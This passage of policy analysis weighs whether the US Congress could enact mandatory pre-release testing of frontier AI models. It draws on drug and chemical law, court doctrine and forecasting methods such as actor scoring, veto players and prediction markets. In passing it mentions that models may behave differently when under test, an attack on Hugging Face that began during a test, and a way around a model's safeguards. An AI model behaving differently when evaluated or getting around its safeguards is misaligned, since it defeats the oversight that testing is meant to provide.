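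The chemical industry dropped its opposition to a stronger federal law because states and the European Union had begun to regulate where the existing law was weak. States restricted flame retardants and other chemicals, and the European Union began to demand safety data in 2007. The American Chemistry Council, the main trade association, then backed reform in return for partial preemption of state laws. Senators introduced a bipartisan bill in 2013, and President Obama signed the reform in June 2016. The EPA can now order tests much more easily and must reach a decision on each new chemical before anyone makes it.

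The preemption clause is more useful to AI negotiators than the testing rules. It overrides state restrictions one chemical at a time, mostly after the EPA has acted on that chemical, and leaves many older state rules in place. An AI law could similarly override state audit duties only for models that a federal evaluator has examined. States would keep their powers over the rest, so opponents could not weaken both levels of oversight by underfunding the federal agency.

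The reform did not solve the staffing problem. GAO found in 2023 that the EPA had usually finished fewer than 10 per cent of its reviews of new chemicals within 90 days.

### Which conditions AI shares

| Law | Final votes | What pushed it through | Position of the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug Amendments (1962) | House 347–0, Senate unanimous | Thalidomide | Opposed the original bill and got its patent terms removed |
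| Toxic Substances Control Act (1976) | House 360–35, Senate 73–6 | Pollution scandals | Divided over a weakened bill |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (2002) | House 423–3, Senate 99–0 | WorldCom, after Enron | Auditors opposed the stricter bill until WorldCom |
| Chemical safety reform (2016) | House 403–12, Senate voice vote | State and European rules | Main trade association in favour |
| FAA funding law (2018) | House 398–23, Senate 93–6 | Expiring authority | Manufacturers wanted more delegation |

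AI policy in late 2026 looks most like chemicals policy before 2016. As then, states and the EU have acted, and the largest companies say they want a national rule. Unlike Obama, however, the current president does not want one. The EPA also had 40 years of experience by 2016, while CAISI is a small office whose testing programme is voluntary.

The laws of 1938, 1962 and 2002 each passed after a disaster struck while a bill was already under discussion. There are plenty of AI bills, but the attack on Hugging Face harmed few voters. The attack also began during a test, whereas a simple toxicity test would have kept the 1937 medicine off the market.

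Congress began with a release-by-default clause for both drugs and chemicals. The clause lasted 24 years for drugs and 40 for chemicals, so sponsors who accept one now as a temporary concession should expect it to last a long time. The near-unanimous votes are also misleading, because they came at the end of long fights, after the most disputed terms had been removed, and because the list includes only efforts that succeeded.

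### Does drug-style approval suit frontier models?

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as mandatory testing that the regulator uses to decide whether a company may go ahead. This veto gives the regulator influence over the tests, because a company that needs approval will run them the way the regulator wants. The veto also makes companies behave well over many years. A drug company earns most from its newest products, so even a rich one would risk future earnings by antagonizing the agency that will judge its next drug.

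They argue that this works for drugs because several conditions hold. The product can be defined, usually as a molecule that stays the same from the trial to the pharmacy. The regulator knows which firms are developing drugs and can see that they are running tests. Researchers know most of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often they happen.

Some arithmetic shows why the last condition matters. If a drug harms one patient in 1,000, the chance that a trial of n patients shows no harm is

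0.999ⁿ

which falls to about 5 per cent when n is 3,000. A clean trial of 3,000 people is therefore fairly good evidence that the drug harms fewer than one patient in 1,000. A tester can run an AI model a million times for much less money, but the runs are only informative if they resemble what real attackers will try. Nor does a drug behave differently because it is in a trial, as a model may.

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the biggest obstacles are enforcement and the poor match between AI evaluations and a regulatory system built on large samples and well-defined risks. They compare today's adversarial testing with the stress tests regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. They also warn against idealising the FDA. Five years after the FDA approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had completed only 26 of the 85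 further studies they had promised.

*Certified Safe* argues in favour, on the grounds that AI development already has stages where a regulator could add checkpoints, and that so few models are dangerous enough to need review that a regulator could examine each one properly. Developers would need permission before training a very large model, and would have to predict its abilities and show how they would protect its weights from theft. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree a list of requirements and an experiment to check each one. The developer could release the model only after it met every requirement, and on conditions that the regulator set.

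The proposal also acknowledges that nobody has a complete list of requirements that would make a model safe, that a company could secretly use a model internally, and that a compute threshold may become a poor guide to danger. Starting oversight before training helps address theft and internal use, but it gives the regulator more to inspect and the developer more reasons to oppose the bill.

The events of 2025 and 2026 support some of the conditions better than others. The firms are easy to identify for now, since about five companies lead the field. They also have a strong incentive to please the regulator because they release new models so often. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 at the government's request soon after Anthropic had to withdraw two models. *Certified Safe* argues that a regulator able to recall products is in effect an approval regulator, and that episode supports the argument.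 The FRONTIER Act's emergency order would be much less like approval, because the Commerce Secretary could use it only against an imminent catastrophe.

Observing what firms do is harder. The Hugging Face attack showed that companies can't always tell what their own models are doing, so an outside regulator needs more than test results.

The product is also hard to define, because a developer can change a model's instructions, tools or safeguards every week without training a new one. The dispute over Claude Fable 5 was about a way around its safeguards, not the underlying model. Measurement has improved most in cybersecurity, where Britain's institute could describe the length of an attack that Mythos could complete. Loss of control still has no measure comparable to a drug's known rate of liver damage. A narrow approval rule for cyber risks therefore looks more workable than a general FDA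 for AI.

Carpenter and Ezell don't regard any of this as final. The FDA's methods and powers developed together over decades, and lighter rules on reporting could teach AI regulators what to measure. But they admit that learning from failures is a poor plan if the first failure could be catastrophic. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) suggest that regulators act before the science is ready by starting with broad duties, such as keeping models safe and secure, under close supervision. The rules would become more specific over time. Congress wouldn't have to write tests into law that are soon out of date, but officials would need a great deal of discretion, and American courts have recently become less willing to defer to them.

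### Testing, disclosure and free speech

A developer challenging a testing law will probably start with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as to silence them. Since *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court has let governments require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in commercial advertising if the burden is reasonable. Courts are much stricter when a law makes a company express an opinion on a disputed subject.

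Two 2024 decisions by the federal appeals court that covers California suggest which AI reporting requirements courts might block. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court blocked parts of a state law that made social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it blocked a requirement that businesses assess whether their online services might expose children to harmful content. A requirement to report whether an AI model might damage democracy or spread falsehoods could look similar. A report on whether the model can break into a computer network is much closer to a factual disclosure.

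On this view, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill faces more legal risk than the FRONTIER Act because its list includes civil liberties and economic competition. The FRONTIER Act's short list of physical and financial disasters gives a judge less reason to suspect that officials care about the content of a model's output.

Requiring government approval before a model's release raises a harder problem. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an appeals court held that computer source code can be protected speech. If publishing model weights is speech too, such a law might be a prior restraint, the kind of restriction that American courts tolerate least. Nobody knows whether the Supreme Court would accept this argument. It may be weaker for weights than for source code, because weights are numbers that no human can read. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida also declined, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI,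 to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

Drafters can prepare for a challenge under *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case in which the Supreme Court said that a licensing system must make the censor go to court, prove its case there, and get a quick decision. Anthropic's draft bill comes close to this by requiring the Commerce Department to ask a judge for an order halting a model. The FRONTIER Act is more vulnerable to such a challenge because its provisional order takes effect without a judge.

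### What agencies may decide after Loper Bright

For 40 years, courts usually accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In June 2024, the Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still find an agency's reasoning persuasive. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court had already ruled that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to claim a power of great economic and political importance.

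These decisions make it risky to base a testing mandate on an old statute, and they also affect new statutes. Suppose Congress required evaluations of "dangerous" models and said nothing more. If the Commerce Department decided that a model was dangerous because it sped up AI research, a developer could ask a court to read the word more narrowly, and the court would not have to defer to the department's interpretation.

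Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still give an agency discretion if the statute openly tells it to define a term or fill in details. The court then mainly checks that the agency has stayed within its limits and acted reasonably. The FRONTIER Act, for example, tells Commerce to write criteria for substantial modifications. So the gradual approach of Schuett and colleagues remains possible, but the bill has to specify who will turn each principle into a rule. Opponents can then attack each such clause as giving bureaucrats unlimited power.

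The Constitution also limits how much government power Congress can give to private evaluators. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a system in which a private company helped calculate a telecommunications charge, because the agency kept the final decision. By that reasoning, an evaluator that reports to the Commerce Department should be constitutional, but one that could block a release on its own authority might not be.

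The Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that people accused of fraud by the SEC have a right to a jury trial when the agency seeks civil penalties. Nobody yet knows how far the rule extends, so a cautious drafter would make the agency sue for large fines in federal court. That takes longer, but the fines are harder to overturn.

### When state rules burden interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have long read this as an implied limit on the states. A state may not favour its own businesses over out-of-state ones. Courts can also strike down a neutral law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits, a test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). In his December 2025 order, Trump told the Justice Department to use the implied limit to argue against state AI laws.

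The argument became weaker in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. Nearly all of the pork sold there came from other states, whose farmers would have to change their barns, but the Court refused to strike down the law merely because it had large effects elsewhere. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to developers wherever they are based and mostly require documents, reports or audits, so they should survive if the courts follow *Ross*.

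A state order to shut down a model, as Newsom's panel has proposed, would be more vulnerable to a legal challenge. If California's order also shut down the model in Texas, the developer could argue that one state was governing the whole country. California could limit the order to its own residents, but an agent running in another state could still attack a hospital in California.

Congress can authorise state laws that would otherwise place too great a burden on interstate commerce. The Supreme Court confirmed this for state insurance taxes in *Prudential Insurance Co. v. Benjamin* (1946), though later decisions require Congress to make its intention unmistakably clear. A federal law that sets minimum testing requirements and explicitly approves stricter state rules would therefore protect those rules from challenges on this ground. Companies that want a single standard may resist such a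 law because of that protection, even if the federal requirements are light.

### How legal risk changes a bill before it passes

The threat of a legal challenge can weaken a testing bill before it reaches court. Opponents tell undecided legislators that the bill is unconstitutional, which lets them vote no without opposing safety. Sponsors respond by cutting the provisions at most legal risk, usually the broad lists of harms and the powers to act without a judge. Civil-liberties groups and progressives who wanted those lists then have less reason to support the bill.

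Support for a bill from OpenAI or Anthropic does not prevent a lawsuit, because a single unwilling developer, such as xAI, can sue. Sponsors therefore have to draft the bill with the company most likely to sue in mind, even if every other developer has accepted the text.

Congress can take some legal precautions without losing much political support. It can record the evidence for each duty, protect trade secrets, and require only factual reports. It can also add a severability clause, which keeps the rest of a law in force if a court strikes down one part.

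That clause needs particular care in a bill that preempts state laws. If a court struck down the federal testing duty but left the preemption in place, neither the federal government nor the states could require the tests. Supporters of state laws could ask for a provision that ends the preemption if the duty is struck down. The companies would probably resist this provision because they would then lose their single national standard, but that risk would give them a reason not to challenge the duty in court.

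## Ways to estimate feasibility before a rule is enacted

A sponsor deciding whether to spend a year on a testing bill has to estimate its chances by weighing everything that helps or hurts it, including the president's opposition and the risk of a lawsuit. Most politicians do this in their heads. Political scientists have developed methods that require people to write down their assumptions, so that others can see which ones they disagree with.

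Analysts can estimate feasibility from the details of the case, such as who wants what and who can stop it (an inside view), or they can ignore most of these details and look at how often similar proposals have succeeded (an outside view). Each method is a useful check on the other, because people who know a bill well tend to forget how many promising bills fail.

### Scoring the actors

Coplin, O'Leary and Vasquez (1972), in *Everyman's Prince*, offered readers a method called PRINCE, which stands for probe, interact, calculate and execute. Coplin and O'Leary (1983), in *Political analysis through the Prince system*, later turned it into a teaching package. GovLoop's *How Do You Analyze Stakeholders?* explains the 1976 edition, which uses the example of a family arguing about what to do for fun. The user lists everyone with a stake in the decision and gives each of them three scores:

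- position, from −3 for strong opposition to +3 for strong support
- power over this decision, from 0 to 3
- salience, from 0 to 3

The user multiplies each actor's three scores and adds up the results:

PRINCE total = Σ (position × power × salience)

Multiplying means that a powerful actor who doesn't care counts for nothing, which is sensible because that actor won't use its power.

Choosing the scores is harder than multiplying them. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita built a forecasting program that needs similar inputs, and his *The Predictioneer's Game Basic Software Training Manual* gives practical advice on choosing them. It defines influence as what an actor could achieve by trying as hard as possible. If one actor scores 100, two others scoring 40 and 60 should together be able to match it. Position means what the actor advocates now, which may differ from what it privately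 wants or expects to get. To judge salience, the manual suggests asking whether the actor would come back from holiday to work on the issue.

An actor's past success is a poor guide to its power. Schneider and his co-authors, in an article on bargaining in the European Union, draw on Brian Barry's argument that actors get what they want partly through luck, when others happen to want the same thing. OpenAI endorsed four California bills after the legislature had passed them, so counting those bills as wins for OpenAI would overstate its influence.

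The table applies the method to a law that would require developers to submit each frontier model for a 30-day government review before release. The scores are invented for illustration, although they roughly follow the positions these actors have taken. The last column is also invented and shows how many days of mandatory review each actor might ask for.

| Actor | Position | Power | Salience | Power × salience | Score | Days wanted |
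|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| President Trump | −2 | 3 | 2 | 6 | −12 | 0 |
| Democratic leaders in Congress | +2 | 3 | 2 | 6 | +12 | 30 |
| Republican senators | −1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | −4 | 10 |
| Sponsors of testing bills | +3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | +9 | 30 |
| Anthropic | +3 | 2 | 3 | 6 | +18 | 30 |
| OpenAI | +2 | 2 | 3 | 6 | +12 | 30 |
| Investors behind Leading the Future | −2 | 2 | 3 | 6 | −12 | 0 |
| Safety groups | +2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | +6 | 90 |
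| Total | | | | 40 | +29 | |

The total of +29 favours supporters, who have 57 of the 85 points on both sides. That 67 per cent is their share of the political weight, not the bill's chance of passing. Some models turn relative weight into a probability. *Multidimensional Bargaining Using KTAB* (2015) describes a toolkit from the Saudi energy research centre KAPSARC in which the chance that one option beats another depends on how much support each gets from its coalition. That may suit a single contest that the stronger side usually wins, but a bill has to win several contests in a row.

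### Forecasting the content of a deal

A related formula predicts what the actors will agree on. It takes the average of their positions, giving more weight to those with more power and salience:

forecast = Σ (power × salience × position) ÷ Σ (power × salience)

A position here is a point on a policy scale, such as the length of a review in days. Bueno de Mesquita's program uses this average as its forecast for each round of bargaining, but he uses the term "influence" for what Coplin and O'Leary call "power". With the numbers in the table, the numerator is 940 and the denominator is 40, so the forecast is a review of 23.5 days.

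His program also reports a weighted median, the position with half the weight on either side. In the example, actors with 16 of the 40 units of weight want ten days or fewer, and actors with another 21 want exactly 30, so the median is 30 days. The idea comes from the median voter theorem, under which the middle voter's position can beat any other when people vote by majority on a single scale. *An introduction to the KAPSARC Toolkit for Behavioral Analysis (KTAB)* (2015) uses the theorem as a foundation for its simplest models.

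The mean is easier to manipulate than the median. If the safety groups asked for 180 days instead of 90, the mean would rise to just over 30 days and the median would not change. A forecaster who uses the mean should therefore be suspicious of extreme opening demands.

Both measures also assume that the actors are arguing about only one issue. A Republican senator might accept 30 days of review if the bill overrode state laws and refuse even ten days if it didn't. KTAB can handle several issues at once by treating each position as a point in a space with several dimensions. But the user must then supply many more scores, and most of them will be guesses.

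### Why a veto breaks the total

If Trump opposed the bill as strongly as the scale allows, with a position of −3, power of 3 and salience of 3, his score would fall from −12 to −27, and the total would still be +14. The bill would have more support than opposition according to the formula, but Trump could veto it, and its supporters would probably lack the votes to override him.

Adding up scores treats a veto, which is only a power to block, the same as a power to get a bill passed. Giving the president a power score of 10 doesn't solve this problem, because it would make his support decisive as well as his opposition, even though the Senate can still block a bill he likes.

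In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis defines a veto player as an actor whose agreement is necessary to change the existing policy. In his theory, a proposal can succeed only if every veto player likes it at least as much as the existing policy. Adding a veto player can never make change easier, and change is hardest when the veto players want very different things.

In the example, no federal law requires a review, so the existing policy is zero days. If Trump also wants zero, he will reject any compromise on length, including the 23.5 days that the weighted mean predicts. If he instead prefers ten days and dislikes deviations in either direction equally, he would accept anything up to 20 days, because 20 is no further from ten than zero is. He would still veto 23.5 days, so the sponsors would have to settle for a shorter review or offer him something else.

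Tsebelis also explains why counting veto players can exaggerate the difficulty. If one veto player's views lie between those of two others, that player adds no obstacle, because any change the other two accept will also satisfy that player. Chuck Schumer and Hakeem Jeffries will each be able to keep a bill off the floor, but they will probably want similar things, so they are closer to one obstacle than two.

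Bueno de Mesquita's program has a separate column for vetoes, and his manual warns users not to confuse a veto with influence. A lawyer, for example, may be able to stop a merger without having much influence over its terms. The manual recommends a smoothed version of the weighted mean for decisions that depend on consensus, but not for those that depend on veto players.

### Multiplying through the veto points

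Since a bill has to get past every veto point, it makes more sense to multiply probabilities than to add scores. For three stages A, B and C, the formula is

P(law) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The chance of passing each stage should be estimated assuming the bill has passed the earlier ones, because passing one stage is some evidence of a bill's strength and may mean it has a better chance at the next.

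The next table gives estimates of the chance that the 30-day review becomes law by January 3, 2029, when the next Congress ends. These numbers are also invented. It has two columns because Trump's attitude affects several stages, not only the last one.

| Stage, assuming the bill has passed the earlier ones | If Trump opposes it | If Trump supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Committees in both chambers approve it | 60% | 70% |
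| The House passes it | 85% | 90% |
| The Senate ends debate and passes it | 25% | 75% |
| The chambers agree on a text that keeps the review | 80% | 90% |
| Trump signs it, or Congress overrides him | 10% | 95% |
| All five | 1% | 40% |

To get a single figure, the forecaster also has to estimate the chance that Trump supports the bill. At 20 per cent, the overall chance is

0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 1% ≈ 9%

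If the chance that Trump supports the bill is 10 per cent, the bill's overall chance falls to 5 per cent, and if it is 40 per cent, the overall chance rises to 17 per cent. If the House were certain to pass the bill whatever Trump thought, the overall chance would rise only from 9 to 10 per cent. A sponsor who believed these numbers should spend much more time finding something to offer the president than collecting House cosponsors.

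Keeping the columns separate also avoids a common mistake. A forecaster might average the two figures in each row, with a 20 per cent weight on Trump's support, and then multiply the five averages. That gives only 4 per cent, less than half the right answer, because it treats the obstacles as independent, when overcoming one tends to make the others easier to overcome. If Trump endorsed the bill, some Republican senators would follow him, and he would be nearly certain to sign it.

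Multiplying probabilities across many stages also magnifies small errors. If a rule must pass five stages and has an 80 per cent chance at each, its overall chance is 33 per cent. At 70 per cent each, it is 17 per cent. A slightly pessimistic forecaster can therefore halve the estimate even though each individual judgment looks reasonable.

A chain also covers only one route. Leaders could add the review to the defence bill without a committee approving it separately. If that route had a 4 per cent chance of success, the total could be as high as 13 per cent.

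### How often similar bills become law

The simplest base rate is the share of introduced bills that become law. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) counts 558 AI-related bills in the six Congresses since 2015, of which 14 (2.5 per cent) became law. Some bills in the current Congress could still pass before it ends in January.

This figure could be too low for a testing requirement. Members of Congress introduce many bills that nobody seriously tries to pass, while a serious testing bill will have party leaders and large companies behind it. Congress may also enact the text of a failed bill as part of a larger law. The figure could also be too high, because the bills that pass tend to be less controversial than a mandate the president opposes.

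The rate also applies to single bills, while the question is usually whether any bill with the requirement will pass. If Congress had ten such bills, each with an independent 2.5 per cent chance, the probability of at least one passing would be 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22 per cent. But the bills wouldn't be independent, because the same president or Senate could stop all ten. The true figure would be between 2.5 and 22 per cent, probably towards the lower end.

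A forecaster can start from the base rate and adjust it for the specifics of the case. A base rate of 2.5 per cent means odds of 1 to 39. Suppose that committee chairs' support is four times as common among bills that become law as among bills that fail. A testing bill with that support would have odds of 4 to 39, or about 9 per cent. This matches the estimate from the chain, but the factor of four and the numbers in the chain are all invented, so the match is not evidence that either estimate is right.

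### Choosing which past rules to compare

Since the drug and chemical laws all passed, a fairer comparison would also include recent technology bills with bipartisan support, whether or not they passed.

- In September 2017 the House passed a bill on self-driving cars by voice vote. It would have overridden some state rules. The Senate never passed its own version.
- In July 2022 a House committee approved a national privacy law by 53 votes to 2. The House never voted on it, partly because California's leaders objected to federal preemption.
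- In March 2022 Congress required operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks. The requirement passed inside a large spending law, ten months after an attack had shut down a major fuel pipeline.
- In 2025 Congress made it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar sponsored the bill, the first lady campaigned for it, and the House passed it by 409 votes to 2.

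Two of these four passed, but that does not give a testing bill a 50 per cent chance, because four cases are too few and another author would have chosen different ones. The pattern they suggest is more useful. Both failures involved a fight over state laws, while the two successes were either attached to a must-pass bill or backed by the White House. A testing bill that bars stricter state laws and lacks Trump's support looks more like the privacy bill than the one on intimate images.

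### Statistical models, experts and markets

Statistical models extend this approach to thousands of bills. In 2017 the researcher John Nay published a model that estimated every bill's chance of enactment. For each Congress from 2001 on, he trained it only on earlier Congresses, so the outcomes it predicted weren't in its training data. When a bill had just been introduced, its context, such as whether its sponsor belonged to the majority party, predicted enactment better than its wording did. Later in the process, the latest wording was the better predictor. Using both always gave the most accurate predictions.

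This suggests that the change of majority in January matters more to the testing bills' chances than a well-drafted clause, at least at first. But Nay's model was trained on bills of every kind, and it couldn't account for the fact that a president had called the danger a hoax, or that the companies a bill would regulate were asking for it.

Surveys of experts can take such facts into account. Dror proposed using the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates anonymously, see how the group answered, and revise their answers over several rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, but the experts can still converge on a shared mistake.

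For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 people who made a living commenting on politics and economics. On average they did little better than simple rules, such as assuming that things would stay as they were. Some forecasters are consistently better than others, and the better ones tend to use many kinds of evidence and change their minds often. A survey about AI bills should therefore include people with good forecasting records as well as people who know about AI.

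On a forecasting market, traders buy contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 9 cents suggests a chance of about 9 per cent. Traders lose money when they are wrong, which gives them a reason to bet according to what they believe. The price changes within minutes of news such as a presidential endorsement.

Prediction markets are less reliable for unlikely events that are years away. Suppose a testing law has a 1 per cent chance of passing within two years, but a contract that pays $1 if it passes costs 6 cents. A sceptic could buy the opposite contract for 94 cents and would almost certainly receive $1, a return of about 3 per cent a year. If a government bond pays 4 per cent, the sceptic has no reason to make the trade, and the price can stay at six times the true chance. Some markets reduce this problem by paying interest on traders' money. An obscure bill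 may also attract few traders, and these may include congressional staff with inside knowledge, whose trades make the price more accurate but are unfair to the others.

Every prediction market also needs a definition of the event. If Congress passed a law that required a review but allowed release by default and provided no money for reviewers, traders would argue about whether it counted as mandatory testing. Two markets with slightly different definitions could show very different prices without either being wrong.

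### How well actor scoring has worked

The best public test of actor scoring comes from the European Union. In *The European Union Decides* (2006), Robert Thomson, Frans Stokman, Christopher Achen and Thomas König collected data on 66 legislative proposals that raised 162 disputed issues. They interviewed officials and others close to the negotiations, who placed each government, the Commission and the Parliament on a scale for each issue and rated how important the issue was to each of them. The team then compared many models' predictions with the actual decisions.

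The weighted mean, which a forecaster can calculate by hand from a table of scores, did about as well as any of the more elaborate models, and better than models based on the formal rules of who votes when. This seems to contradict Tsebelis, since it suggests that a forecaster can ignore the formal procedure.

But the results don't transfer easily to a contested bill in Congress. EU governments usually look for a compromise that nearly all of them can accept, even when a majority could outvote the rest. The test also concerned the content of decisions, while the main question about a testing mandate is whether there will be a decision at all. The weighted mean may be a reasonable guide to the length of the review if Trump has already agreed to sign something.

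Bueno de Mesquita has long claimed that his model is right about 90 per cent of the time. He bases this partly on the work of Stanley Feder, a CIA analyst who reported in the 1990s that the agency had used a version of the model on many questions. Feder found that the model and the analysts both forecast well, but the model was about twice as likely to predict the exact outcome. This is an advantage over the analysts, though a smaller one than the 90 per cent figure suggests.

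Critics reply that outsiders can't check most of the forecasts, because Bueno de Mesquita made many of them for governments and private clients. Jason Scholz and colleagues tried to reconstruct the model in 2011 and found the published descriptions incomplete. In the European comparison, an earlier version of the model did worse than the simple weighted mean. Bueno de Mesquita has since published a new version and reports better results on the same data. It is also unclear how much of the accuracy comes from the model and how much from the experts who supply the scores.

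A 90 per cent success rate also means little unless we know how hard the questions were. Someone who predicted that every AI bill since 2015 would fail would have been right more than 97 per cent of the time but missed all 14 that passed.

### An expert rating from 2022

*Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (Hadley, 2022) was an early attempt to compare the prospects of AI audits with those of other policies. Hadley, a data scientist at the research institute RTI International, reviewed the literature on nine policies and rated each as low, medium or high on its barriers to widespread adoption, how likely organisations were to use it voluntarily, and its potential impact.

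| Policy | Barriers | Voluntary use | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment audits or assessments | High | Medium | High |
| Accountability after deployment | High | Low | High |
| Licensing or certifying AI developers | High | Low | Medium |
| AI ethics statements | Low | High | Low |
| Databases of AI systems or incidents | Low | Low | Low |

The other four policies, such as supporting research and education, fell in the middle for both barriers and impact. No policy combined low barriers with a high impact. The audits faced high barriers because the tools were immature, overhead costs were high, and legislation was difficult. She noted that most attempts to require audits by law in the United States had failed because of industry resistance and the projected cost and complexity.

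Hadley gave audits the highest priority for federal agencies and companies, and no priority for Congress or the states. She worried that state audits would create a patchwork of rules. What has happened since only partly matches her priorities. The leading companies do test their models voluntarily, as a "medium" rating would suggest. But federal agencies have not been able to make testing mandatory without Congress, and one state, Illinois, has required yearly audits of frontier developers.

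It would be unfair to count this as a failed forecast, because Hadley was recommending priorities and wrote before ChatGPT made general-purpose models a political issue. Her category also combines independent audits with companies' self-assessments, and it covers systems such as hiring software. The larger weakness is that the ratings come from one person and have no dates or probabilities, so "high barriers" could mean a 5 per cent chance in two years or a 40 per cent chance in ten.

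Her review includes a useful warning that a licensing system can be adopted and then barely used. Texas began to license software engineers in 1998, and a national exam followed in 2013. Only 81 people took the exam in five sittings before the examiners discontinued it in 2019. A licensing system for AI verifiers could also be enacted and attract few applicants, although the FRONTIER Act lowers this risk by requiring the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers.

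### Simulating the actors with language models

GPS-Bench, which Le and colleagues published in September 2026, tests whether language models can predict the fate and effects of AI policies. It covers 1,233 laws, bills, regulations and other policy documents. For each one, the researchers assemble a dated record of what people could have known before the decision, including votes, lobbying reports and company filings. A language model then predicts whether the measure will pass, which of 34 types of actor it will affect, and whether it will help or harm each of them.

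They compared several ways of making these predictions. In the joint version, the model considers the whole policy and all the actors at once. In the separate version, it plays one actor at a time, using only what that actor would know. In other versions, the simulated actors can read one another's positions or exchange messages before they answer. The tests used policy measures dated 2024 or later.

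Le and colleagues measured the model's predictions of passage by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of adopted measures predicted correctly and the share of failed measures predicted correctly. A forecaster who always predicts failure gets every failed measure right and every adopted measure wrong, and so scores 0.50 however rarely measures pass.

| Information used | Balanced accuracy for passage |
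|---|---|
| Only the jurisdiction | 0.86 |
| The bill | 0.80 |
| The bill and the events that led up to it | 0.89 |

When given the bill, the model did worse than a simple rule based only on where the bill came from. When also given the preceding events, it did slightly better than the rule. A version with several simulated actors scored 0.96, but Le and colleagues consider that result contaminated and treat it only as an upper limit.

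Most of the predictive power seems to come from the venue. The collection mixes American bills, which usually fail, with measures from governments that adopt most of what they publish. The venue is therefore a reasonable first thing to consider, but it doesn't help someone compare two testing bills in the same Congress, and the benchmark doesn't show that the model could predict which of them would pass.

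Contamination is hard to avoid in such tests because a language model's training data may include the outcome. The training data for the researchers' main model ends in September 2021, which helps, but a proper test of passage also required measures that had definitely failed after that date, and the researchers found only three. They therefore left a fully uncontaminated test of passage out of their main results. They have saved 68 predictions to check after the current Congress adjourns on January 3. If those bills pass at the usual rate for AI bills, fewer than two will become law, so even a perfect score wouldn't prove much.

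Splitting the work among simulated actors made the predictions worse. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions of whether a measure would help or harm each actor scored 0.77 when made jointly, 0.65 when actors were simulated separately, and 0.70 when the separate actors exchanged messages for three rounds. The separate simulations also too often classified an actor as affected by a policy. Surveys of human stakeholders may have the same problem, since few lobbyists will say that a bill doesn't concern their clients.

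In a study of the 2022 American controls on chip exports, the simulated actors also never changed their positions, even though the ten of them sent one another 270 arguments over ten rounds. In the real debate about testing, OpenAI moved within about two years from preferring voluntary commitments to asking for a law. A simulation in which nobody changes sides could miss the shifts that make a bill feasible.

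When the researchers asked the actors to propose joint action instead, some pairs chose each other. One pair was Anthropic and OpenAI on California's SB 1047, although in reality OpenAI opposed the bill and Anthropic moved to cautious support. Le and colleagues caution that a matched pair shows a shared interest, not an actual agreement.

They found that detailed descriptions of actors' interests improved the predictions of two language models but made those of a third much worse, lowering its score from 0.61 to 0.45. Examples of what actors had done were more reliable, which is another reason for people who score actors by hand to judge companies by what they do about specific bills.

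### Can an estimate make itself true?

If respected analysts say that mandatory testing can't pass, donors may fund something else, staff may stop drafting, and senators may decline to cosponsor a bill they expect to fail. The bill then fails, and the analysts appear to have been right. The sociologist Robert Merton called this pattern a self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948. The risk is greatest when a coalition is still small and each possible member is waiting to see whether others will join.

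Publishing an estimate can also make it wrong. If analysts announce that a strict law is likely, its supporters may relax and Leading the Future may spend another $50 million against it. Publication could raise or lower the law's chances, probably depending on which side is better organised when the estimate appears.

Even where pessimism does discourage supporters, it usually can't make every estimate come true. Suppose a bill would have a 4 per cent chance if everyone thought it hopeless, and that each extra point of perceived chance adds half a point to the real one. Then

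real chance = 4% + ½ × perceived chance

If everyone believes the chance is zero, the actual chance is 4 per cent, and if everyone believes it is 20 per cent, the actual chance is 14 per cent. Only a shared belief in 8 per cent matches the chance that results from it. Honest forecasters who keep checking their estimates against the evidence would move towards 8 per cent from either direction. An analyst who says "impossible" does lower the chance but is still wrong, because it would be 4 per cent even if everyone agreed.

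Analysts can answer the objection in practice by stating a date and conditions with every estimate. Dror designed his methods for this kind of prediction to handle different time spans and combinations of assumptions. In the worked example, "mandatory review is infeasible" would become "about 1 per cent by January 2029 if the president opposes it, and about 40 per cent if he supports it." Supporters can see from the longer statement what they would have to change, and it gives them no reason to abandon work that could matter after 2029.

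Some tools for estimating feasibility are also meant to help users change it. PoliMap's *Important Notes about PolicyMaker 5*, a guide to software that organises information about players, their positions and their power, lists designing strategies to influence a policy's feasibility among the software's purposes. A user who scores the actors, predicts that a bill will fail, and then wins over its most important opponent makes the first estimate wrong by acting on it.

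Attaching conditions to a forecast doesn't completely remove the problem. Readers may remember the 1 per cent and forget the conditions, particularly if the number appears in a headline. The chance that Trump changes his mind is also an estimate, and if people think it is tiny, they may not try to persuade him. Advocates and lobbyists also have reasons to publish numbers that suit them. Forecasters can limit this by recording their estimates and reasons before the outcome is known and letting others score them later, preferably over many bills. One bill becoming law after a 9 per cent forecast doesn't show that the forecast was bad, but if a quarter of the bills that someone rated at 9 per cent become law, that person has been far too pessimistic.
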